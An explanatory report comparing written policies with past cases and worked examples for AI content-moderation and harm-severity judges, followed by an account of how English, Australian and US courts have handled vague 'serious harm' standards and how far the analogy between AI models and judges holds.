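*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested the two kinds of guidance against each other. Its benchmark, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, split equally between random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that resemble those, and posts from organisations such as universities and news outlets. Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's official definitions, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.813, and a third researcher settled most of their disputes.

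The models received either Bluesky's written policy, which is about 3,000 words, or short definitions of the labels plus past moderation decisions. These decisions included ten examples of each of nine kinds of harmful post, and ten safe posts. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best F1 on the random posts with both methods, scoring 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with the examples.

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful posts that the model flags:

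F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model with very low precision or recall scores near 0. Correct "safe" verdicts don't raise the score, so a model can't do well by calling everything safe. This matters because only about 24 of the random posts were harmful, judging by the published scores. With the written policy, Gemini flagged about 29 posts, 16 of them harmful. Its precision was 55%, its recall was 67%, and its F1 was therefore 0.60. These are the approximate counts that the scores imply for several systems:

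| Judge | Guidance | Harmful posts found (of 24) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Written policy | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Examples | 16 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Written policy | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 22 | 48 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Written policy | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Examples | 21 | 56 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | – | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |

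The difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is a single false alarm. Examples made Gemma and GPT apply a much lower threshold for calling a post harmful, although their F1 scores changed little. Each model found six or seven more harmful posts and raised about 25 more false alarms, and its signal detection criterion, which measures this threshold, fell by about 0.6. A company that would rather review 25 harmless posts than miss six harmful ones might prefer Gemma with examples, despite its lower F1.

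This shift may have come from missing rules rather than from the examples. To save space, the researchers left the policy's detailed rules out of the prompts with examples, and those rules contain exceptions, such as one for crude language that isn't aimed at anyone. Adding the detailed rules to prompts that had only the short definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

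The examples were also poor guides to the threshold. All the safe ones came from organisations, whose posts are rarely close to breaking the rules. Bluesky's moderation system labelled the harmful ones, and when the researchers reviewed a sample of such decisions, they judged about a sixth of the posts to be safe. Gemma and the other open-weight models also had to judge each post three times, once for each group of harms, and one "harmful" verdict was enough to flag it, which lowered the threshold. The near-tie therefore shows that a detailed policy can match a mediocre set of examples, but a better set might have done more.

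The method of choosing examples made a large difference. Majumdar and colleagues tried random examples, "prototypical" examples close to the average post for their label, and "contextual" examples most similar to the post under review. Across ten models, the false-alarm rate was 13.6% with prototypical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with contextual ones. The contextual result is surprising, since similar cases ought to be the most relevant. The researchers suggest that models matched superficial words and images instead of judging the content.

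Their design may have contributed to this. A harmless joke containing a swear word was presented with the ten rude posts most similar to it, while the safe examples, from universities and newsrooms, were very different from it. A model that reasonably followed the closest precedent would have flagged the joke. Contextual selection might work much better if the stored cases included harmless jokes with swear words.

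Adding examples also made Gemma take more than six times as long per post and raised the cost of running GPT-5.6 Terra on the whole benchmark from $63 to about $2,000. Much of the extra time came from the images in the example posts, so a dozen short written cases about hospital stays would cost far less.

### Past decisions as binding precedents

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, found a large advantage for past decisions over written rules. Their method has three steps:

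1. **Retrieve.** Software converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Select.** A person or a language model looks at each of the 15, along with the decision made at the time, and marks whether it applies to the new case.
3. **Decide.** The most common decision among the selected cases becomes the verdict. If there is a tie, the closest of the tied cases settles it.

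The judge compares the new case with past ones and doesn't have to decide directly whether it is serious. For the man's week in hospital, the judge might reject six of the 15 past cases because those patients had permanent injuries. If past reviewers called six of the remaining nine "serious", the system labels the new case "serious" too.

Chen and Zhang tested the method with five groups that had different standards. For three communities on Reddit, a discussion site, the task was to predict whether moderators had kept or removed a comment. For two groups of people with different experiences of online abuse, it was to predict how toxic the group would find a post on a scale from 1 to 5. The comparison was with people or a model using the community's published rules, or the original instructions for rating toxicity. This table gives the gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

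| Group whose standard applied | Gain for people | Gain for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| People who had seen toxic posts but never been the target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who had seen toxic posts and been the target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The gains are large but imprecise. The human result for r/Coronavirus, for example, comes from a single batch of ten comments.

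The researchers also tested whether precedents have to be binding to improve accuracy. After marking which past cases applied, the human participants gave their own verdicts, which could differ from the majority verdict in those cases. In the four groups with significant gains, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on the rules. Seeing relevant precedents didn't reliably help people unless the precedents decided the outcome.

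The r/AmItheAsshole group showed the opposite pattern. There, free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than verdicts based on the rules, and binding precedents brought no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community tolerates more ambiguity than the others, but they didn't test this explanation. They also couldn't try non-binding precedents with the language model, because the cases wouldn't all fit into one prompt.

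Binding precedents may help partly through averaging. A free verdict is one person's opinion, while a binding verdict combines up to 15 earlier decisions, which cancels some of the noise in each. A company could check this by comparing binding verdicts with the majority verdict of several independent reviewers.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely reason is that the past decisions and the correct answers in Chen and Zhang's study came from the same moderators or groups of raters. Communities often enforce unwritten norms, and past decisions reveal them. The two groups of toxicity raters also had identical written guidelines, so the guidelines couldn't reflect any difference between their standards.

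In ModerationBench, researchers set the correct answers by applying Bluesky's official definitions, while the examples came from Bluesky's own moderation system. The written policy was therefore closer to the correct answers than the examples were. In both studies, the guidance that shared a source with the correct answers had an advantage.

The written rules also differed in quality. Chen and Zhang used rules that communities had published for their members. Majumdar and colleagues, with help from an AI model, prepared detailed descriptions of what each label covers and included them in the policy they gave models, which left less for examples to add.

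The two studies also used different models. Chen and Zhang used a now-obsolete preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which may have struggled to apply a list of rules but handled 15 small comparisons well. The 2026 models in ModerationBench are better at following long instructions, so precedents might help them less. We can't separate these explanations, because the studies differ in the source of the answers, the rules, the models and the use of precedents.

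Whether the company should use past decisions depends on where its standard comes from. If experienced nurses have spent years deciding which reports are serious and nobody has written down how, their decisions probably contain information that a definition would miss. If a policy team has just chosen a new threshold, old decisions may teach the model the wrong threshold.

### Replacing the judge with stored cases

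In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the model's judgment altogether. Their system rates posts on the Chinese platform RedNote for hostility between men and women on a four-level scale from safe to high risk. A model first rewrites each post as a fixed set of fields, including its topic, main claim and any risky phrases, quoted word for word. Software then retrieves the 16 most similar posts from a library of 40,000 that human moderators have labelled.

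Each stored post has its own similarity cutoff, and its label counts as a vote only if the new post meets that cutoff. The new post gets the label with the most votes. If no stored post is close enough, the case goes to a person. This is a useful safeguard for rare harms, because a prompted model would usually give a verdict even on a case unlike any it had seen.

The system's precision and recall, averaged over the four levels, were both about 84%. A Qwen3.5 model with the written policy and no examples scored about 50%. As in Chen and Zhang's study, the stored cases and the correct answers came from the same moderators, which favoured the use of stored cases.

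Lu and colleagues then changed the policy by adding exemptions, such as those for legal education and factual discussion of one person. This changed the correct label for a fifth of all posts. With updated stored labels, the system's precision and recall stayed at about 83%, while those of a model fine-tuned on labelled posts fell from 77% to about 65%. Updating the labels is quick for engineers because it needs no retraining, but it takes a lot of moderators' time. If the changes were spread evenly across posts, about 8,000 stored posts needed new labels.

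The system also retrieved the same five closest cases for every test post in each of five runs. When GPT-6.1 Sol did the rewriting instead of the researchers' own model, the closest cases changed for about 12% of safe posts and 8% of risky ones. The researchers did not test whether the system ignores irrelevant changes in wording, and repeatability doesn't show that it does.

A library like this has to be large, balanced and varied:

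| Library | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| 40,000 distinct cases, equal numbers for each label | 83.8 |
| 5,000 cases | 72.3 |
| 1,000 cases | 64.0 |
| 40,000 cases, commonest label eight times as frequent as the rarest | 69.3 |
| 40,000 cases, three quarters of them with near-duplicates | 69.5 |

The library with many near-duplicates still had about 17,000 distinct groups of cases. Going by the results for library size, a library with that many distinct cases should have scored about 78. The duplicates themselves therefore seem to have lowered the score, probably by outvoting more relevant cases. An incident that many users report could have the same effect in the company's library, so the company should store it only once.

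### How examples mislead

Few companies have thousands of labelled cases of serious harm, so most will put a handful of examples in a prompt. Carelessly chosen examples can be worse than none. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models either a one-sentence definition of a harm or six random examples, three harmful and three safe. Replacing the definition with examples lowered the average F1 from 0.752 to 0.707 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.810 to 0.741 for Qwen2.5 7B.

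| Category | Llama: definition | Llama: examples | Qwen: definition | Qwen: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.916 | 0.923 | 0.939 | 0.927 |
| Hate | 0.757 | 0.728 | 0.817 | 0.803 |
| Violence | 0.658 | 0.582 | 0.782 | 0.645 |
| Harassment | 0.640 | 0.610 | 0.670 | 0.551 |
| Self-harm | 0.788 | 0.691 | 0.842 | 0.779 |

The researchers call the examples brittle in the more subjective categories. Three random threats are unlikely to show where violent content begins, and a model may rely on a detail they happen to share. Both models date from 2024, and larger ones may do better. In a separate test on advertisements, a full policy written by experts gave the best results overall. It helped most with misleading financial claims, where F1 was 0.83 with the expert section and 0.55 with a one-sentence definition instead.

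Examples seem to help more when paired with a short rule. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), three older models gave fewer harmful answers when given brief rules and illustrative cases than when given a long list of rules.

The mix of "yes" and "no" examples can also shift a model's threshold for saying "yes". *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on deciding whether answers to questions about videos were correct, with four worked examples in its prompt. In one dataset, human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted about 55% when two examples were "yes" and two were "no", but 86% when three were "yes" and one was "no". With the three "yes" examples, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected seven.

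The reverse imbalance, with one "yes" and three "no" examples, had almost no effect, and the model accepted 58%. A second dataset showed the same pattern. Ahmad and colleagues think the model already tended to answer "yes", so extra "yes" examples strengthened that tendency while extra "no" examples only offset it. The evidence is weak because only one set had three "yes" examples, and that set also contained a different mix of questions. The researchers found a similar but smaller effect with single examples, which makes the direction of the effect more believable.

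A judge could rate harms too severely or too leniently, so a tester can't predict which imbalance in the examples will do damage. ModerationBench included nine harmful examples for every safe one, which may have helped lower GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds. The choice of examples also matters. When Ahmad and colleagues used a single example, changing it shifted the accuracy the judge reported by up to 18 points.

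Surface similarity is a particular problem for severity because retrieval software can match two reports about heart medicine even if one patient spent a night in hospital and the other died. A broken hip may be a much better precedent for the man's week in hospital than another heart problem. Lu and colleagues' fixed fields reduce this problem. On a balanced sample of posts, precision for risky ones was 67% when the software compared the original text, 74% with summaries and 88% with the fields. For health reports, useful fields might be danger to life, nights in hospital and days of lost function.

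Past decisions can also conflict, as when one reviewer calls a four-night hospital stay serious and another calls a six-night stay for the same illness not serious. Chen and Zhang settle such conflicts by majority vote, so a vote of eight to seven produces the same verdict as a vote of 15 to none. A close vote may mean that the case is borderline, that reviewers were careless, or that the standard changed between decisions. The company should record the split and have someone read the conflicting cases. If the cases differ in a feature that matters, such as danger to life, a written reason can explain both verdicts. Otherwise, the company has to remove one of the decisions.

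### Choosing pairs near the threshold

Matched pairs are probably the safest examples to start with. In each pair, one case falls just above the threshold, the other falls just below it, and only one feature differs. A pair shows roughly where the threshold lies and which feature matters. None of the studies above tested such pairs, so this advice is inferred from the failures they found.

A company could build its set like this:

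1. Mark the intended threshold on the graded cases, using the expert panel or the policy team, before writing any examples.
2. Find the parts of the definition on which models or reviewers disagree. A pair showing that four nights is below a five-night limit would be a waste of space.
3. For each of those parts, write one case on each side of the threshold, close to it but far enough away that most experts agree on both verdicts. Keep every other fact the same.
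4. Add a reason that names the deciding feature and states which facts made no difference.
5. Compare the new pair with the existing examples, and resolve any conflict.
6. Test the set on cases that appear nowhere in the prompt.

Pairs keep the numbers of "serious" and "not serious" examples equal. They should also cover several kinds of harm, or the model may learn that only hip injuries and heart problems count as serious.

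The company's draft definition counts a harm as serious if the patient "lost a physical or mental ability for at least 30 days". The 30 days are clear, but "lost" isn't, because many injured people can still do something slowly or with an aid. This pair shows where the company wants the line:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts | A woman of 45 follows a chatbot's advice to take two medicines together, becomes dizzy, falls and injures her hip. She spends one night in hospital, is never in danger, and recovers fully after six weeks. | The same |
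| Difference | For the six weeks, she can't leave home without another person's help. | For the six weeks, she walks slowly with a stick but goes out and shops alone. |
| Verdict | Serious | Not serious |

The reason could read: "An ability is lost when the person needs someone else's help with everyday tasks that depend on it. Pain, slowness or a walking aid isn't enough. The injury, the night in hospital and the length of recovery are the same in both cases and did not decide the verdict."

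A model might still copy the verdict of whichever example a new case resembles. Held-out cases can detect this if their surface details point to the wrong answer:

| Held-out case | Example it resembles | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with a hip injury sends her neighbour for groceries in the first week, then shops alone with a stick for five weeks | Case 1 | Not serious |
| A man with a hip injury walks with a stick for six weeks but can't get down his front steps without his son | Case 2 | Serious |
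| A man is too confused for five weeks to take his daily medicines without help | Neither | Serious |
| A woman tires easily for five weeks but runs her household alone | Neither | Not serious |

A model that copies will tend to get the two hip injuries wrong. A model that gets those right but fails on the confused man has probably learned a rule about walking instead of the general reason. The company needs several cases of each kind, with repeated runs, because a model could get any one of them right by luck.

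The company should also run the full set of graded cases with and without the examples. Suppose the experts' threshold is at level 5.0 and the model's is at 5.8 with the definition alone. Examples that bring the model's threshold to 5.1 are useful, but examples that bring it to 3.5 have made the model too strict, even if the model answers every held-out case about lost abilities correctly. Trying several sets of pairs, in different orders, will show how much of the change comes from the specific cases the company wrote. As with a rewritten rule, agreement between models isn't enough to show that the examples helped.

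## How courts made vague standards more predictable

Judges had to decide what counts as "serious" harm long before AI models did, usually without a definition as detailed as the health chatbot company's. They relied largely on past cases. Like a worked example, a published judgment describes what happened, gives a verdict and explains it. Lower courts have to follow it or explain why it doesn't apply. Courts have clarified the severity threshold in English defamation law this way, but in English law on violent injury they have left the threshold to juries.

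### Rules and standards

"Drive no faster than 30 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Under the definition in *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. For example, a rule might list the chemicals that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard might ban "hazardous" releases and leave a court to decide, after a spill, whether the chemical was hazardous. The difference is one of degree, because lawmakers can add a partial list or some criteria to a standard.

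Rules aren't always simpler than standards. Tax codes contain extremely detailed rules, while a jury applying an open-ended standard may consider only a few facts.

A rule costs more to write, because someone has to study the chemicals first. A standard costs more to use, because each firm and each court has to work out the answer for itself. In a simplified version of Kaplow's argument, suppose that a rule costs F more to write than a standard and saves c each time someone applies it. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of uses, n, is large enough:

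n > F / c

If the research for a rule costs £50,000 and the rule saves £20 per use, it pays for itself after 2,500 uses. Each time a firm checks the law before acting counts as a use, so a rule can be worth writing even if it produces few lawsuits. The choice between a rule and a standard depends on how often each kind of situation arises, so Kaplow would write rules for dry-cleaning fluids, which many small firms use, and leave rare substances to a standard.

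A precedent turns part of a standard into a rule. Once a high court has held that a certain solvent is hazardous, firms and lower courts no longer have to work that out. The standard therefore becomes easier to apply as courts decide more cases, at least for situations that recur. Kaplow doubts, however, that waiting for cases is a good way to develop rules. People go without guidance until the ruling comes, sometimes for decades, and the court may learn about only one spill, when a study could have covered many. Lawmakers can also announce a rule early and revise it when they know more.

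### "Serious harm" to reputation

In English law, someone who publishes a defamatory statement may have to pay damages to the person whose reputation it harms. Courts traditionally presumed that defamatory words had done some damage, and they judged whether words were defamatory without looking at how many people had read them. Since 2005, judges and Parliament have added a minimum level of harm in several steps:

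| Step | What it settled |
|---|---|
| *Jameel* (2005) | A court can stop a claim if the damage is trivial |
| *Thornton* (2010) | Words are defamatory only if they substantially affect how others see the person, or tend to |
| Defamation Act 2013, section 1 | The harm to reputation must be "serious" |
| *Lachaux*, High Court (2015) | The claimant must prove serious harm as a fact |
| *Lachaux*, Court of Appeal (2017) | It is enough that the words tend to cause serious harm |
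| *Lachaux*, Supreme Court (2019) | The claimant must prove serious harm as a fact |

In *Jameel*, a Saudi businessman sued the publisher of the Wall Street Journal over an online article. Only five people in England had opened the disputed material, and three of them were connected to him. According to *Defamation Act 2013* (Tench, 2014), the Court of Appeal halted the case as an abuse of process because the harm was negligible. Lord Phillips, one of the judges, said the game would not have been "worth the wick", let alone the candle. *Thornton* then made a minimum level of seriousness part of the definition of defamation.

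Section 1 raised the threshold, so a statement is now defamatory only if its publication "has caused or is likely to cause serious harm" to the claimant's reputation. For a business, serious harm means serious financial loss. Parliament didn't define "serious" or make clear whether courts should measure the harm by the words themselves or by their effect on readers.

The UK Supreme Court considered that question in *Lachaux (Respondent) v Independent Print Ltd and another (Appellants)* (2019). Bruno Lachaux had sued three newspapers over articles alleging, among other things, that he had been violent towards his wife. The High Court judge, Mark Warby, looked at the articles' actual effects and found that four of the five had caused serious harm. The Court of Appeal agreed with the result but focused on the articles' wording. According to the law firm RPC's *Seriously limiting serious harm*,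 it held that section 1 had only raised the *Thornton* threshold from "substantial" to "serious". The Supreme Court also upheld the result but restored Warby's approach.

All three courts gave the same verdict on the same articles but applied different tests, so a tester who compared only the verdicts would have recorded perfect agreement. But suppose a website falsely accuses a man of murder, and only two strangers read the page and neither believes it. The harm would probably be serious under the Court of Appeal's test, because the accusation is so grave, but probably not under the Supreme Court's. The tests led to the same verdict in Lachaux's case because the allegations against him were grave and also reached many readers.

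The Supreme Court also clarified which facts matter. Lachaux could rely on the gravity of the allegations, the scale of publication, and the likelihood that the articles had reached people who knew him or would meet him later. A judge could infer harm from these facts without testimony from witnesses that they thought less of him, which made the test less demanding than the newspapers might have hoped.

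Later decisions have shown when judges will draw that inference. Wilson, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Defamation Act 2013*, describe several:

- In *Riley v Murray* (2021), a tweet with 94 replies, 661 retweets and 1,764 likes gave the judge a solid basis for inferring serious harm.
- In *Dyson v MGN* (2023), the judge refused to infer it from publication in a national newspaper, so a large audience isn't always enough.
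- In *Banks v Cadwalladr* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that harm can be serious even if most of the audience already thinks badly of the claimant. If the publisher has a defence for only part of the time that a statement was available, the claimant has to show serious harm from the rest.
- In *Gubarev v Orbis* (2020), the judge indicated that a business usually needs more than a grave allegation and a large audience to show serious financial loss.

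At the other extreme, Milliner (2025) reports in *Defamation in the digital age* that the High Court threw out a claim over a single Facebook post, seen by about 50 people, about a family dispute.

These cases help lawyers predict the outcome when a false accusation of a serious crime spreads widely or when a family quarrel reaches a few dozen people. For cases in between, they mainly show lawyers which evidence to collect. No court has set a minimum number of readers, and a minimum probably wouldn't make sense, because a false accusation sent only to a person's employer can do more damage than a viral insult.

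More than a decade after section 1 came into force, judges still make mistakes when they apply the test, and a 2025 appeal was still clarifying it. *Simon Blake and others v Laurence Fox* (2025) arose from an online argument in which Fox, an actor, called two men paedophiles after they had accused him of racism. The trial judge awarded each man £90,000 and dismissed Fox's own claims because she found that the accusations hadn't seriously harmed him. The Court of Appeal halved the awards, held that Fox had suffered serious harm, and sent the remaining issues in his claims back for a retrial. The trial judge had made what 5RB's *Blake v Fox [2025] EWCA Civ 1321* (2025) calls material errors of law about causation. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys explains that a statement has to contribute materially to the harm but doesn't have to be the main cause.

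Some of the consistency in this area may come from one judge, Warby, who decided *Lachaux* in the High Court and later gave the Court of Appeal's leading judgments on serious harm in *Banks* and *Blake v Fox*. The pharmacists who trained towards their most experienced colleague's judgment reached agreement in a similar way.

The number of claims hardly changed after the Act. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *“No revolution” says the Supreme Court as it rules on defamation* (2019), claimants started an average of 163 cases a year in 2010–2013 and 158 a year in 2014–2017. These figures don't show whether the law became more predictable, since social media may have increased the number of disputes while the higher threshold discouraged weak claims. A direct test would give several judges the same facts and compare their verdicts, as researchers have done with doctors.

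Most Australian states adopted a similar requirement in 2021. In *Newman v Whittington* (2022), the Supreme Court of New South Wales followed *Lachaux* and required proof of actual or likely harm. English decisions don't bind Australian courts, but the Australian judge could use their published reasoning to start with an answer that English courts had taken five years to reach. However, if either side asks, an Australian judge normally decides before the trial whether the harm was serious, while English judges now usually decide this at the trial.

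### "Grievous bodily harm"

English courts took a different approach to violent injury. An 1861 law makes it a crime to inflict "grievous bodily harm", and in *DPP v Smith* (1960) the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that "grievous" means "really serious". It gave no further definition, so each jury must decide whether a broken jaw, for example, is really serious.

Later cases settled some questions about which facts count. In *R v Ireland* (1997), the House of Lords held that psychiatric illness can be bodily harm. In *R v Bollom* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that a jury should consider the victim's age and health, so bruises that would be minor on a healthy adult might be really serious on a baby. But neither court explained how much harm is enough.

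Jury verdicts can't fill that gap, because juries give no reasons and one jury's verdict doesn't bind the next. Even a thousand trials about broken jaws would set no precedent on whether a broken jaw is really serious. Defamation cases used to go to juries too, but the 2013 Act made trial by judge the norm, so judges now publish reasons for most decisions about serious harm to reputation.

Prosecutors need a more specific guide because they have to choose the charge before a jury hears the case. Crown Prosecution Service guidance has listed examples of really serious harm, including permanent disability, visible disfigurement, broken bones and heavy blood loss. Such a list can make charges more consistent, but juries don't have to follow it. It also has borderline cases, such as a cracked little finger, which is a broken bone but which few people would call really serious.

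One argument for leaving the decision to juries is that members of the public may reflect current attitudes better than a definition from 1960 would, and they can judge injuries that nobody thought to list. But two defendants who caused the same injury may then get different verdicts, with no way to tell whether either jury was wrong.

### What each mechanism does

Courts and lawmakers have several ways to make a vague standard more predictable:

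| Mechanism | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Show which facts decided the case | A judge may leave out what really influenced her |
| Binding precedent | Makes lower courts follow a ruling even if they disagree with it | Spreads mistakes as well as good answers |
| Appeal | Corrects errors and gives lower courts one answer | Depends on someone having the money and motive to appeal |
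| Distinguishing | Lets a court treat a new case differently because of a relevant difference in the facts | Too many exceptions can make a rule unclear |
| Official guidance | Gives answers before a case reaches court | May not bind the court |
| Striking down a law | Removes wording that courts can't apply predictably | Leaves a gap until lawmakers replace it |

As a last resort, American courts can strike down a criminal law under the "void for vagueness" doctrine if it invites arbitrary enforcement or doesn't give people fair warning of what it covers. The doctrine doesn't require perfect precision, and many laws with words like "reasonable" and "substantial" survive.

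*Johnson v. United States* (2015) shows that precedent can fail to clarify a severity threshold. A federal law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for illegally possessing a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Violent felonies included any that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Between 2007 and 2011, the US Supreme Court decided four cases about this phrase. It held that attempted burglary and fleeing from the police in a car met the description, but drunk driving and failing to report to prison didn't. Its reasoning shifted from case to case, and lower courts continued to disagree. In *Johnson*, the Court concluded that it had failed to find a workable meaning, and struck the phrase down.

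The problem came partly from the word "serious" and partly from having judges imagine the "ordinary case" of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was, instead of looking at what the defendant had done. A judge who pictures a burglar meeting the homeowner will see more risk than one who pictures an empty house. The Court noted that laws based on the risk of a person's actual conduct were generally not in doubt. The psychiatrists who had to imagine a chatbot's users faced a similar difficulty.

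### When case law doesn't settle

The best long-run evidence against steady convergence comes from US building disputes. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) studied all 461 state appeal decisions they could find from 1970 to 2005 that applied the "economic loss rule" to construction. Under this rule, a homeowner whose badly installed windows let in rain can't sue the builder for negligence just to recover the cost of refitting them, and has to rely on her contract. If the rain ruins her furniture, she can sue for negligence, because damage to other property is a widely accepted exception.

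The researchers recorded whether each court applied the rule or made an exception. They counted an exception as idiosyncratic if only a few states accepted it or courts within a state disagreed about it.

| Decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the rule | 290 | 63% |
| Made a widely accepted exception | 114 | 25% |
| Made an idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12% |

Exceptions became less common until the early 1990s, then more common again. Idiosyncratic exceptions fell to about 10% of cases by the mid-1990s before rising. Niblett and colleagues point out that if they had written the paper ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged.

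For every decision that relied on an idiosyncratic exception, the researchers found a factually similar case in which a court had applied the rule. For example, Colorado courts let homeowners sue builders for negligence, but Utah courts didn't. Judges on the same court also disagreed more often about these exceptions. At least one judge dissented in 19% of the decisions that made an idiosyncratic exception, compared with 9% of those that made a widely accepted one.

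The late rise in exceptions came partly from changes in the claims people brought. When courts rejected one argument, lawyers had a reason to try another. Users can also adapt their requests to get the verdict they want from an AI model, so a threshold that looks stable in a test may become less predictable once they learn how it works.

The study doesn't show that precedent is useless. State courts don't have to follow one another, and no higher court can normally settle a question of state law for all of them, so differences between Colorado and Utah aren't failures of binding precedent. Contradictory decisions within Illinois and within Florida are better evidence that precedent failed. The rise in idiosyncratic exceptions after 1995 is uncertain (t = 1.83, a little short of the usual cutoff of about 2), although the rise in exceptions overall after 1988 is clearer (t = 2.28).

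Another problem is that appeals overrepresent unsettled questions, because people rarely pay for an appeal when both sides can predict the result. Niblett and colleagues argue that this didn't distort their findings, because they recorded the rule each court stated and not who won. But once everyone accepts an exception, disputes about it may stop reaching appeal courts. New exceptions would then make up a larger share of the remaining cases, which could make the law look less settled than it is.

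Theory also gives reasons to expect only partial convergence. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) modelled judges who have personal biases and can distinguish earlier cases, though doing so is a personal burden. On average, the law improved and became more precise because judges with different views offset one another's biases. An earlier paper, *The Evolution of Precedent*, found that the law reaches fully efficient rules only under very special conditions. Inefficient law can still be predictable, however, since courts could settle permanently on a bad rule.

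Whether judges distinguish earlier rulings or overrule them also matters. Suppose the first judge holds that any hospital stay of five nights or more is serious harm. A more lenient judge might distinguish that case by excluding patients who stayed only for observation. The law now considers both the length of the stay and the reason for it, and most of the first ruling survives. If she instead overruled it and raised the threshold to ten nights, the next strict judge could lower it to five again. In *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), Gennaioli and Shleifer found that overruling produces unstable rules that rarely become efficient.

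### Vague words and general words

Wording also affects whether judges agree. Some research on international law distinguishes vague terms, which have unclear edges, from general terms, which cover broad categories. "Serious" is vague, but "vehicle" is mainly general because it covers bicycles, lorries and machines not yet invented. On this account, vague terms lead to different readings because each side can defend its own, while general terms help people agree that a new case belongs to an existing category.

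Three ways to describe the same threshold show the difference:

| Wording | Type | A week in hospital with a heart problem | A night in hospital after an injury from a new kind of device |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious harm" | Vague | Unclear | Unclear |
| "A stroke, a severe burn or a broken bone" | Specific | Not covered | Covered only if the injury is on the list |
| "Any harm that needs a night in hospital" | General | Covered | Covered |

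One experiment tested this idea with 450 law students and lawyers, who advised on whether a fictional treaty restricted a new satellite. Participants tended to read specific terms as covering a satellite based on familiar technology but not one with a new kind of orbit, and more general terms as covering both. The result hardly changed when participants were advising the government that wanted to launch the satellite.

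The experiment supports the claim about generality better than the claim about vagueness. The more general treaty also contained vague terms, and no version was vague without being general. The results therefore suggest that general wording can outweigh some vagueness, but they don't show how much disagreement vague wording causes by itself. All the participants also had American legal training, which may have helped them agree.

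The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a general clause and a specific list can work well together. Its lists of controlled chemicals didn't include novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after an attack with one in England. But using novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the Convention also has a general definition that covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. The omission mainly affected declarations and inspections, although supporters of general wording cite it as an example of a treaty that was too specific.

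General wording has a drawback for severity thresholds, because the easiest way to make a category clear is often to make it broad. The European Commission's draft guidance did this by including every condition that needs a hospital stay.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that AI models closely resemble judges. Both use past patterns to decide new cases, and both have to interpret principles that don't settle every case. He compares a model's training data to precedent and its answer to a court's ruling. Other researchers made similar comparisons when they borrowed methods of legal interpretation to rewrite AI rules or used past moderation decisions as binding precedents.

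Caputo points out that telling a model to be "just" or to do what is "good for humanity" leaves most of the interpretation to it. He recommends adding human decisions about varied cases to show what each principle means. But he warns that cases alone aren't enough, because any two cases are alike in countless ways and something has to identify the similarities that matter. The health chatbot company had this problem with its example of the 75-year-old patient.

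But training data is a poor substitute for precedent. A lawyer can identify the ruling that governs a case, argue that it doesn't apply, or ask a higher court to overrule it. People usually can't trace a model's verdict to a particular text in its training data. The data also mixes court rulings, news reports and careless comments without marking which should bind the model. Training mostly teaches a model patterns, rather than binding it to particular decisions in the way that precedent can bind a judge even when she thinks a decision is wrong.

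A model's own verdicts don't normally become precedents either. When an operator runs each case in a separate conversation, the model decides it without seeing its earlier verdicts. A standard therefore gradually turns into a rule, as Kaplow describes, only if someone stores past decisions and gives the model the relevant ones. Otherwise, a model resembles a jury more than a judge, except that the same model decides every case.

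Models can write reasons, but those reasons have less effect than a court's. The reason a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. Caputo acknowledges that human judges may also invent justifications after reaching a decision. Published reasons can still constrain judges, because lawyers quote them in later cases and appeal judges look for contradictions. If a model writes that a harm was serious because the patient's life was in danger, nothing makes it apply that reason to the next patient.

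Appeals are rare too. Someone who loses a defamation case knows it and has a motive to find the judge's mistake, but a user may never learn that a model classified her injury as minor. Caputo suggests using AI to check whether a human judge's decision fits past cases, and a company could check a model's verdicts the same way. But a second model may repeat the first one's errors, as happened with the models that rated stereotypes, and it has no personal stake in finding them.

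Courts also differ in having many judges with different views. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, that diversity helps cancel out biases over time. A company that uses one AI model for every case avoids disagreement between judges but repeats the same bias in every case.

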